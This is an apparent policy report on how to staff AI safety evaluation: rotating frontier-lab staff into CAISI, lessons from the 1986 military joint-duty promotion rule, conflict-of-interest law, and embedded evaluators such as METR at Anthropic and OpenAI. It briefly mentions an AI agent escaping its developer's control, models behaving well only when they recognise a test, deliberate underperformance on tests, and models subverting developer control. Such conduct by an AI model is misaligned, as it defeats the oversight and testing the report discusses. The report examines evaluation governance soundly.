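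Congress would also have to decide which developers to cover. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer is "large" if, over three years, it has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds rise to $5 billion and $10 billion. If the rule covered only very large developers, a smaller rival could recruit their best people by promising promotion without the year in government. A company could not avoid the rule by splitting up, because the bill counts affiliates' revenue and spending together.

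### Contracts and pledges

The government could instead make the rule a condition of its contracts, so that only developers whose senior staff had served at an evaluator could sell models to federal agencies. Contracting officers would enforce it by refusing or ending contracts, and a firm that lied about its staff could face triple damages under the False Claims Act. This might not need a new statute, but it would reach only developers that want federal business, and it would be easier to evade. Federal contracts often list the "key personnel" who will do the work, and a developer could fill that list with people from its government sales division who had served at an evaluator, while its research leaders never did. It could also sell through a cloud company, which would be the official contractor.

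A voluntary pledge would be quicker still, but nobody outside the firms would enforce it. The developers could jointly promise to require government service for their top research posts, with each firm deciding which posts counted. A firm could then redefine "top research post" as soon as the promise became inconvenient, and firms would again have an incentive to hold back good people while others sent theirs.

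The FRONTIER Act could make such a pledge partly enforceable. It would require large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their internal governance practices. If a developer wrote the service requirement into its framework, outside auditors would check every year whether it had complied, and a breach could bring the fine of up to $1 million a day. But the developer could still remove the requirement if it published a justification within 30 days.

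## The case for voluntary exchanges of staff

Supporters of voluntary exchange think government evaluators mainly lack up-to-date technical knowledge, which staff on loan from developers can provide without anyone's promotion depending on the exchange. A promotion rule is meant to reach future chief executives, but CAISI needs people who know how developers are training models this year, whether or not they will ever run a company.

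The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, made a detailed version of this argument in a November 2025 report on "surge capacity", the ability to bring outside experts into government within days of an AI emergency. One emergency the report describes is an AI agent escaping its developer's control and spreading across computer networks. The institute argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on the federal payroll at industry salaries would cost far too much, and that the companies doing the work have the most current expertise. An expert who spends most of the year at a developer stays up to date at the developer's expense.

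Ordinary hiring is too slow for this. Even the faster federal routes usually take three to six months, and a top-secret clearance often takes a year or more. The institute therefore wants a National AI Reserve Corps, whose members would get their clearances in advance, keep their normal jobs and train together perhaps twice a year. It considers housing the corps at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, but doubts that CAISI has the resources or the crisis experience. Several researchers at frontier developers told the institute they would be less likely to join if the Department of Homeland Security ran the corps.

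A similar proposal came from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration that worries more about the United States falling behind in AI. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) suggests a part-time reserve whose members would work for the government up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. Congress could give the Pentagon $100 million to try it.

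Both proposals depend on employers agreeing to release staff temporarily. The Institute for Law & AI admits that a company may be least willing to release its experts in a crisis, when it needs them too. A reserve also suits emergencies better than routine testing. A developer's staff are probably busiest around a big launch, and rival firms often launch models within weeks of each other, so CAISI's reservists could be unavailable just when it has several models to test.

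### Exchanges that already exist

The closest thing to a standing exchange with industry is the Pentagon's Public-Private Talent Exchange, which Congress created in the defence act for fiscal 2017. According to the Department of Defense's *PPTE Information Paper* (2025), a company can lend an employee for three months to two years, renewable up to four years in total. The company keeps paying the employee and may not charge the cost to a federal contract. The employee may not do inherently governmental work, and either side can end the loan at any time. At least a fifth of the visiting employees each year must come from small businesses.

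Pentagon civilians can also work temporarily at companies. They keep their government pay, and afterwards they must work for the government for twice as long as they were away. This protects the Pentagon from paying for an employee's year at a technology firm and then losing them to it.

The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places Appendix 1* (2021) listed a salary ceiling of $172,500 for visitors from industry, which would have excluded most researchers at a frontier AI developer. The department's 2025 terms include no such ceiling.

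The defence act for fiscal 2026 removed another obstacle. Visitors used to face the same limits as former federal employees on contacting their old office. The Defense Department's *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026) gives the example of an engineer who, under the old rules, could not communicate with her former Pentagon office for one to two years after returning to her company. She can now do so immediately. The department says the old limits led many top experts to decline, but neither document gives the number of participants, so it is hard to tell whether companies have much interest in the exchange or whether the change has helped.

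The exchange covers only the Defense Department, so it cannot bring anyone to CAISI. It might cover the NSA, a defense agency, and so let a developer's employee work on the government's classified cyber tests.

Congress authorised a similar exchange for the intelligence agencies in 2019. It too could lead to the NSA but not to the Commerce Department.

In June 2025 the Army tried a smaller arrangement, commissioning four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new Army Reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. They advise the Army for about 120 hours a year and did not have to give up their jobs. That is three working weeks, which is enough time to give advice but hardly enough to learn how an agency tests models. Still, the unit shows that senior people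 will volunteer when the commitment is small and the title is attractive.

The US Tech Force is much larger. The federal Office of Personnel Management announced it in December 2025 and plans to place groups of 1,000 fellows in technical jobs across the government for one or two years. Mahmood reports more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month. This is evidence that people would volunteer, although expressing interest does not commit anyone to serve, and the figure does not show how many came from frontier developers.

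### Routes into CAISSI

An older programme, under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres. GAO reviewed its use at four agencies, including NASA and the Energy Department, and found that they had brought in top scientists to lead complex technical projects. CAISI could use it to borrow someone from a nonprofit such as METR, but not from a for-profit company, even a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, which has a legal duty to consider more than its shareholders' interests.

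A developer's employee would need one of the other routes below. The terms come from the Institute for Law & AI and, for the Tech Force, Mahmood.

| Route | Open to developers' staff? | Who pays? | How long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | No | Government, lender or both | Two years, extendable to four |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Yes | Government, or the employer if the expert waives government pay | Up to two years full-time; indefinitely if called in only as needed |
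| Industry exchange under Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring rules | Yes | Government | Up to four years |
| US Tech Force | Yes, as a federal fellow | Host agency | One to two years |

The expert appointment has the most obvious appeal because the developer could keep paying its researcher's full salary. But federal rules forbid experts to do work that the agency's regular employees do. CAISI's regular employees test models, so a visiting researcher could advise on a difficult new kind of test but might not be allowed to help run the ordinary ones.

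A Schedule A exchange avoids that problem but puts the visitor on government pay. Mahmood puts the 2025 ceiling on the ordinary federal pay scale at $195,200, while the median software engineer at leading AI companies earns more than $500,000. A researcher on $500,000 would lose at least $304,800 by spending a year at CAISI, unless the law allowed her employer to make up the difference.

The Tech Force has the same pay gap, and the host agency pays the fellows' salaries. Mahmood wants Congress to give the programme $50 million to cover a third of each fellow's salary. For 1,000 fellows, that implies an average salary of about $150,000. Ten fellows would cost CAISSI $1.5 million a year, or 15% of its budget. The subsidy would reduce that to $1 million.

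A visitor takes up other people's time even when the host pays nothing. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places* (2021) found that successful exchanges need a clear strategy and considerable management effort. Federal News Network's *Time to breathe new life into government-industry exchange programs* reports that many exchanges have "fallen flat". Jeri Buchholz, formerly NASA's head of personnel, told the outlet that plenty of people would gladly spend a year or two in public service if they could do so without leaving their employer, but that old rules get in the way.

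### A researcher who owns company shares

Suppose Anthropic lends a hypothetical researcher, Hannah Weiss, to CAISI for a year. She owns some Anthropic shares and will receive more as long as she stays with the company.

Federal criminal law bars Weiss from participating personally and substantially in any specific government matter that would directly and predictably affect her finances. That clearly rules out testing Anthropic's next model. It could also rule out testing OpenAI's, if a bad result would benefit Anthropic by delaying a competing product. Promised shares create a conflict as soon as the company grants them, even if Weiss cannot yet sell them.

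Weiss could divest by selling her Anthropic shares. Regular federal employees who must sell can often postpone the capital gains tax, but she might still lose the shares she had not yet received. Selling would not solve the main problem, because the law also treats an employer's financial interests as the employee's own. As long as Weiss is on leave from Anthropic and expects to return, she has a conflict of interest in matters affecting the company, even if she owns none of its shares.

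That leaves recusal, which means staying out of any matter where she has a conflict. A purchasing official with shares in one supplier can usually hand the few affected decisions to a colleague. But CAISSI deals with a small number of competing frontier developers, so Weiss might have to stay out of much of its most important work. She could still help with general methods, such as detecting when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The centre could also ask for a waiver, but ethics officials decide those case by case.

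Her salary is a separate problem because Anthropic normally may not pay her for government work. The law makes an exception for "special government employees", whom an agency expects to need for no more than 130 days in a year. They can draw their company salary on days when they work for the government, even if the government also pays them. Both reserve proposals rely on this status, but people who hold it still may not work on matters that affect their own finances, and 130 days is only about half a working year. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reports that Sacks, an investor who served as a White House AI adviser under this status, left the post in March 2026 when his 130 days ran out.

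After returning to Anthropic, Weiss could never represent the company before the government on a specific matter in which she had played a substantial part at CAISI, such as the evaluation of a particular model. The Pentagon's recent exemption would not help her, since it applies only to visitors in its own exchange. She could still go back to research and explain to colleagues in general terms how government testers think.

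The Institute for Law & AI accepts that company staff could sway decisions in their employers' favour, but thinks the danger is smaller in a surge because the work is brief and mostly technical. That argument is reasonable for someone who spends ten days stopping a runaway agent, but weaker for someone who spends a year on tests that could influence whether a company may sell its model abroad. Even in a surge, if the agent came from Weiss's own employer, she might be the most useful person to call and also have the clearest conflict of interest.

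Borrowing staff from nonprofits reduces these problems but doesn't end the arguments about influence. Ben Buchanan advised the Biden White House on AI while Georgetown University kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* points out that a foundation paid for almost all of his Georgetown centre's work, and that the foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major early investor in Anthropic. That does not show that Buchanan favoured Anthropic, but a secondee from the company itself would face much more direct questions.

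Making service compulsory would not remove these legal obstacles. If every future research director had to spend a year at CAISI, Congress would have to relax the conflict rules, confine visitors to work that did not affect their employers, or make them resign first with no guaranteed job to return to. Relaxing the rules would remove protections that exist for good reason, and requiring resignation would make the posting much less attractive.

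### Britain and Japan

Britain's AI Security Institute has mostly avoided divided employment by hiring people outright. A researcher who leaves Google DeepMind for the institute no longer has to please a manager at DeepMind, although she may still own shares in its parent company or hope to return. British departments can also take staff on secondment from companies.

The institute cannot stop its recruits leaving again. Senior British civil servants need approval for most outside jobs they take within two years of leaving, and the government can attach conditions, such as a ban on lobbying former colleagues. In the United States, too, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. Voluntary exchanges would make such moves temporary, so the government could expect its staff back instead of having to keep replacing them, as it does under open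 recruitment.

When Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, the government chose Akiko Murakami, then chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Japan, as its first head. An insurer uses AI but does not compete to build frontier models, so an executive from one brings industry experience with fewer conflicts of interest. Murakami would probably know less than an OpenAI researcher about how such models are trained.

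### The Collin Burns episode

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, had the kind of background that supporters of exchange want. The Commerce Department picked him to direct the American centre in April 2026 and dropped him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that he was still being onboarded when the department chose his replacement, Chris Fall, and corrected an earlier version that said Burns would leave the centre. MeriTalk's *Trump administration taps Chris Fall to lead CAISI* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign as director, which suggests he already held the post. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November says he was hired and then fired. Burns may have formally accepted the job before he had done much of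 it, which would explain some of the difference.

The Post also reported that officials removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. His LinkedIn profile publicly listed him there from December 2024. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction. Anthropic was then fighting the administration over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Fall came from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, and had no connection to Anthropic.

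Burns was changing jobs, so he had less reason to protect Anthropic than someone on loan from it would have. If the Post's account is right, he still lost the job because of his connection to the company. A researcher thinking of volunteering would have to consider whether her employer might fall out with the White House during her year away. Developers on good terms with the administration would find it easier to place their people, and CAISI's visitors could come mostly from those firms.

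## The case for outside evaluators who do not change sides

Hannah Weiss, the hypothetical Anthropic researcher on loan to the government, has a conflict of interest because she expects to go back to Anthropic. The third position avoids this conflict by sending an outside evaluator to work inside the developer instead. The evaluator has much the same access as the developer's employees but stays on another organisation's payroll. In the strict version, the evaluator has never worked for a developer and never will.

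Supporters want the evaluator inside the company because outsiders who test only a finished model can miss a lot. A model may behave well only when it recognises a test, and someone who can read its training records has a better chance of noticing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They would check whether the firm kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the proposal at once, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September 2026.

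### Rules on independence

Six days later came the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. The forum is a group of twelve research organisations. Its letter sets these minimum conditions:

- No developer should own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.
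- Each developer should take in several evaluation organisations and let them disagree in public.
- Evaluators should control what they write. Developers may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and only within a time limit.
- Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

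Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators who have expertise, including an understanding of how tests go wrong, and who are independent, meaning that they hold no equity in the developer and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, takes staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation under review.

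None of these rules stops people from changing sides. A researcher could leave OpenAI, sell her shares and start evaluating OpenAI's models soon afterwards, provided her new employer disclosed the conflict and took some steps to reduce it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, for this reason. AEF-1's criterion is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor, which leaves out anyone who has just quit or is weighing a job offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

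Bak-Coleman found that one of METR's assessors was in talks with Anthropic about a job while METR was assessing the company. METR disclosed the talks but could still truthfully answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman also found that another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI.

The strict position therefore goes further than the standards evaluators currently set for themselves. It would also make hiring harder for them, because many of the people who understand how developers train models learned it by working for one. A cooling-off period would restrict hiring less than a permanent ban. OpenAI's rules for embedded assessors already cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, though the forum's letter does not mention cooling-off periods.

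### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving six METR staff employee-like access. They have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic described their access to tools and systems as nearly equal to that of its own risk-assessment team, which comes close to what the forum wants. METR publishes its risk assessments itself. Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions of some sensitive material.

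Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a much bigger project than METR's. Accenture's staff will attack models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

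*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. The forum's letter allows payment that does not depend on the findings, but a consulting firm still has an obvious reason to keep a valuable long-term client happy.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets them publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already signalled in September that it wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

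The individual terms below come from OpenAI, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a commentary that quotes the agreements at length. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through its training.

| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication |
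|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: six staff, four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); probably a later test of its monitoring systems | Checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run | General terms: independent publication, with possible redactions and delays |
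| Transluce: six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts | Own report, with possible redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The internal workings of models, through Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

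Apollo faces an unusual restriction on using what OpenAI employees tell it. If an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If the engineer is not on the approved list, Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with her, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

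Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused. The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most serious limit, since developers may use their strongest models in-house for months before release. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get an unredacted report, but the public will not.

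Goodfire is the least like an inspector. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like ordinary contracting, because OpenAI's researchers are its main audience. He also relays a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule Goodfire out as an assessor.

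Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to people outside the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but thinks they clearly fall short of Altman's pledge.

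### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far on what embedding can achieve is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

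METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests largely on an index combining many test scores. The index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

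Inside access gave METR important information that the public lacked. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version of the same report, which METR got to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Readers of the public report would not have known that the company was so close to the factor-of-two threshold.

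METR also disagreed with its host in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The difficulty came with publication, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the missing evidence was open to several interpretations, and outside researchers cannot examine it to reach their own. A CAISI official who relied on the published report would have the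 same problem.

In September, Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of how people could lose control of AI is too young for outsiders to "verify" safety as an auditor verifies accounts. There are no settled methods, and researchers cannot develop any if they have to trust judgements whose basis they cannot see. Her argument also applies to government evaluators who keep their evidence secret.

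METR's stay was only a partial test of the new arrangement. Anthropic announced employee-like access about nine weeks into the stay, and Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The six people there now may well see more, but whether the public learns more depends on what Anthropic chooses to redact.

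### Friends, free tokens and revocable access

Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no two months before METR's assessment came out.

Some of the objection is about personal relationships. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. METR's defenders can point to its candour and to its public disagreement with Anthropic over the warning threshold. That is decent evidence that METR doesn't just repeat what its friends tell it, but one disagreement can't show how the friendships affect its closer judgements.

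Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) suggests that many people would, because staff and money circulate among AI companies, charities and evaluators. The public would probably not accept the same arrangement for an oil company.

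METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free tokens, the units by which developers charge for the use of their models. Gyges thinks these are worth millions of dollars. In the Anthropic assessment, METR used them mostly to analyse data, so they were more like an auditor's free use of a client's computers than a fee. METR's other funding is harder to judge. Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders invested in Anthropic, supported the organisation METR split off from and funded a RAND programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its direct tie to the foundation.

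METR had about 35 employees in September, while Anthropic has thousands. Two or three people could investigate one question for eleven weeks, but not watch the whole company. METR can afford to grow, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But many of the people it would most want to hire work at developers, and the strict version of this position would forbid it to hire them.

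The objection about power is the hardest to answer. A bank can't tell its government supervisor to leave, but Anthropic can tell METR to. Mowshowitz observed that nobody forced OpenAI to let assessors in, which also means that nobody can force it to keep them. Throwing out a well-known evaluator would be embarrassing, and the right to report refusals and redactions makes quieter obstruction more visible. Neither helps much if the evaluator softens its report to be invited back next year.

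Employees who talk frankly to an embedded assessor may also risk retaliation. The forum's letter would protect evaluators from it, but not a developer's own staff. An approved list like OpenAI's may reassure the people on it, since nobody can easily accuse them of an unauthorised conversation.

### Private evaluators and the government

Outside evaluators embedded at a developer learn much of what rotation is supposed to teach them about it, and they learn it faster. METR's staff saw Anthropic's computing and staffing figures within weeks. A researcher on loan from Anthropic to CAISI would already know some of this, but her duty of confidentiality would probably prevent her from sharing it.

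Developers' staff learn little about evaluation in return. A head of research may pick something up from a METR team working in her building, but she would have to work as an evaluator to experience writing a report with half the evidence missing.

These evaluators do not work for the government either. METR works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, so some of its general expertise reaches public bodies. That does not mean those bodies also receive what METR learns in confidence about a particular company.

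The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not appear to change this. As Anthropic describes it, signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which can be private organisations. OpenAI presents its four November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord, and none of the four assessors is a public body.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since gone further and made embedded evaluators one of five principles for federal legislation. A law could stop developers from ending the arrangement whenever they liked, which would answer much of Gyges's complaint about power. It would not by itself make the evaluators civil servants. Amodei's example in September was METR, and the FRONTIER Act also relies on private auditors, though the government would license them. Congress could instead require developers to admit CAISSI's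 own staff, but the centre would have few people to send on its present budget.

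## Did the promotion rule reduce separation between the services?

The case for copying the 1986 law assumes that it worked, which can mean that the services sent better officers to joint posts, that officers changed their attitudes towards the other services, or that the services fought better together. A promotion rule acts most directly on who takes a joint post. It can change attitudes only through what officers experience there, and it can improve a military operation only if those officers later help to run one. The evidence is strongest on who served in joint posts and weakest on how operations went.

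### Better officers in joint posts

Most of the evidence about the officers who held joint posts before 1986 is testimony. Lawrence Korb, a former assistant defense secretary for manpower, testified that officers on joint duty were mostly not the "best and brightest" (Soriano 1989, *Title IV--Joint Officer Personnel Policy*). There are few numbers, but GAO found that only a minority of the Air Force's new generals in 1986 and 1987 had worked in joint organisations.

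According to figures for all the services that GAO published in December 2002, 51% of the officers selected for general or admiral in fiscal 1995 had the joint experience that the law required, and the other 49% needed waivers. The share with joint experience rose to 80% by 1999 but then slipped a little, and in 2001 one in four new generals and admirals still had a waiver. Compliance therefore improved after 1995, but the Pentagon did not report the figures in this form before then, so they can't be used to measure the change since 1986.

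Pentagon officials thought the one-in-four figure was misleading without a breakdown by type of waiver. Their objection is reasonable, since some waivers cover doctors, lawyers and chaplains, but the Pentagon could not supply the breakdown. GAO had separate figures for waivers "for the good of the service", which matter most because they go to officers who may later hold senior joint commands. The defense secretary granted 185 of these waivers between 1989 and 2001, covering 11% of promotions to general or admiral. The number peaked at 25 in 1995 and fell to three in 1999. In 2000 the secretary capped them at 10% of each year's promotions.

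Between 1995 and 2000, the Marine Corps used these waivers for 19% of its new brigadier generals, the Army used them for 17% of its new brigadier generals, and the Navy used them for 13% of its new admirals, while the Air Force used only one waiver.

Some of the officers who avoided joint duty were those Congress most wanted to reach. The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* (2000) found that the services could still groom officers without joint experience until they reached one-star rank, and that these officers were usually their very best.

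### Promotion rates below general

GAO's figures on promotion to lieutenant colonel, colonel and similar ranks start in fiscal 1988, so they do not allow a comparison with the years before the law either. They do show whether the services met the law's targets more often over time. Each comparison in the table covers one service, one rank and one year.

| Officers with service in | Target: promotion rate at least equal to that of | Targets met, 1988–94 | Targets met, 1995–2001 |
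|---|---|---|---|
| The Joint Staff | Their own service's headquarters staff | 43 of 68 (63%) | 55 of 60 (92%) |
| Any joint post, as designated joint specialists | Their own service's headquarters staff | 26 of 52 (50%) | 37 of 50 (74%) |
| Other joint posts | All officers in their service | 41 of 82 (50%) | 60 of 84 (71%) |

The improvement was uneven. Among officers in joint posts outside the Joint Staff, the Navy missed its target for promotion to captain in all 14 years, and the Army met its target for promotion to colonel only twice. In 2001, a Navy commander therefore still had good reason to worry that taking a job at a defense agency would hurt his chances of promotion, although a job on the Joint Staff had become fairly safe.

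In December 2001 Congress lowered the promotion target for joint specialists for three years, requiring the services only to promote them at the average rate for all officers. *10 USC 662* now applies that standard to joint-qualified officers with no time limit. GAO calculated that, with few exceptions, the services would have met the lower standard every year since 1988. A service that meets it today may therefore be doing no better than one that missed the higher target in 1990.

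The closest evidence to a before-and-after test comes from the Navy. In *An Analysis of Naval Officers Serving on Joint Duty*, Kovach (1996) studied officers whom promotion boards considered for commander or captain between 1988 and 1994. The Navy gives a personnel code to officers who complete a joint tour, and those who received it after 1 October 1989 had significantly better performance reports than those who received it earlier. The law passed on 1 October 1986, so anyone who had finished a three-year tour by 1 October 1989 had begun it under the old system.

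Joint duty also became an advantage for surface warfare officers, a large group who serve on ships. They were less likely to become commanders if they had received the code before October 1989, but significantly more likely if they had received it afterwards. A joint tour made little statistically detectable difference to the next promotion, to captain.

These results are good evidence that the Navy began sending stronger officers to joint posts. They do not show which part of the law caused the change, because the law introduced the joint-duty requirement for admirals and the promotion-rate targets at the same time. The targets may have mattered more at these ranks, since most commanders never become admirals.

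### How the services met their targets

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, studied the joint-officer system for the Joint Staff. Its report, *How Many Can Be Joint?* (Harrell, Schank and colleagues, 1996), argued that the promotion comparisons were so flawed that a service could treat its joint officers fairly and still miss its target.

They illustrated this with invented numbers. A service promotes 60% of the candidates in one speciality and 40% of those in another, whether or not they have done joint duty. The second speciality supplies 100 of the 150 candidates with joint duty, but only 150 of the 350 candidates overall. The promotion rate is 47% for the joint group and 51% for all candidates. The service misses its target only because its joint posts need more people from the speciality with the lower promotion rate.

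The comparisons also gave the services a reason to manipulate who was designated a joint specialist. A service could raise the specialists' promotion rate by designating a rising officer, even if it had no intention of sending him to another joint post. It could also keep up the rate for officers in ordinary joint posts by refusing to designate a strong one, since designation would remove him from that group. RAND thought both practices were sensible for the services but contrary to what Congress wanted.

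By 2000 the Congressional Research Service found that likelihood of promotion had become a top priority when the services chose specialists. In its example, a lieutenant colonel who was an expert on Russia might be the perfect desk officer for the Joint Staff, but his service could refuse to send him because he was unlikely to make colonel and would lower its promotion rate. Only 29% of specialists returned to joint duty after their designation, and fewer than 10% returned twice.

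An AI firm with a similar target could likewise fill its postings at CAISSI with people it already planned to promote, regardless of how much they knew about testing, and report excellent promotion rates.

### The shortage of specialists

Harrell and colleagues at RAND also examined how many joint posts the services could support, given the requirement that joint specialists or nominees fill about half of them. They built a simulation for each service that followed officers through joint school and a joint tour until the officers became specialists or left the service. They concluded that the services could support about 9,900 joint posts, compared with about 8,300 on the original list.

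A much simpler calculation gives nearly the same limit. The joint schools had 1,089 places in 1994. If 84% of their graduates went on to three-year joint tours, the share GAO later recorded, about 2,740 nominees would be serving at any time. Another 1,000 specialists would hold the posts marked as critical, for a total of 3,740 officers. Specialists and nominees had to fill half the list. Officers with scarce combat skills could become nominees without attending the school, but they could fill no more than 12.5% of the list, so the 3,740 had to fill at least 37.5%. That limits the list to roughly 10,000 posts (3,740 divided by 0.375).

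The number of school places was therefore the main constraint. RAND's companion study of the posts found that almost everyone in them spent some time on joint matters, so there was no shortage of joint work.

In fiscal 2001, according to GAO, specialists held only 331 of the 808 critical posts, or 41%. Officers who were not specialists held 311 on waivers, and the rest were empty. Five years earlier, nonspecialists had held 9% of the critical posts. RAND had been too optimistic in thinking that the services could produce enough specialists to fill these posts, though perhaps with some difficulty in the seven years after its forecast.

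The shortage of specialists was partly artificial, because about 2,700 officers met the requirements but had not received the designation. The promotion rule was meant to protect specialists, but it made the services reluctant to designate them. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had been selective because specialists had to meet the higher promotion target.

Commanders did not always want a specialist. When they requested a waiver, the reason they gave most often was that the best candidate was not a specialist. The Congressional Research Service found that commands sometimes moved the "critical" label to a post they could leave empty, so they could fill the important post with whomever they liked. By then, many of the posts with the label were among the least important.

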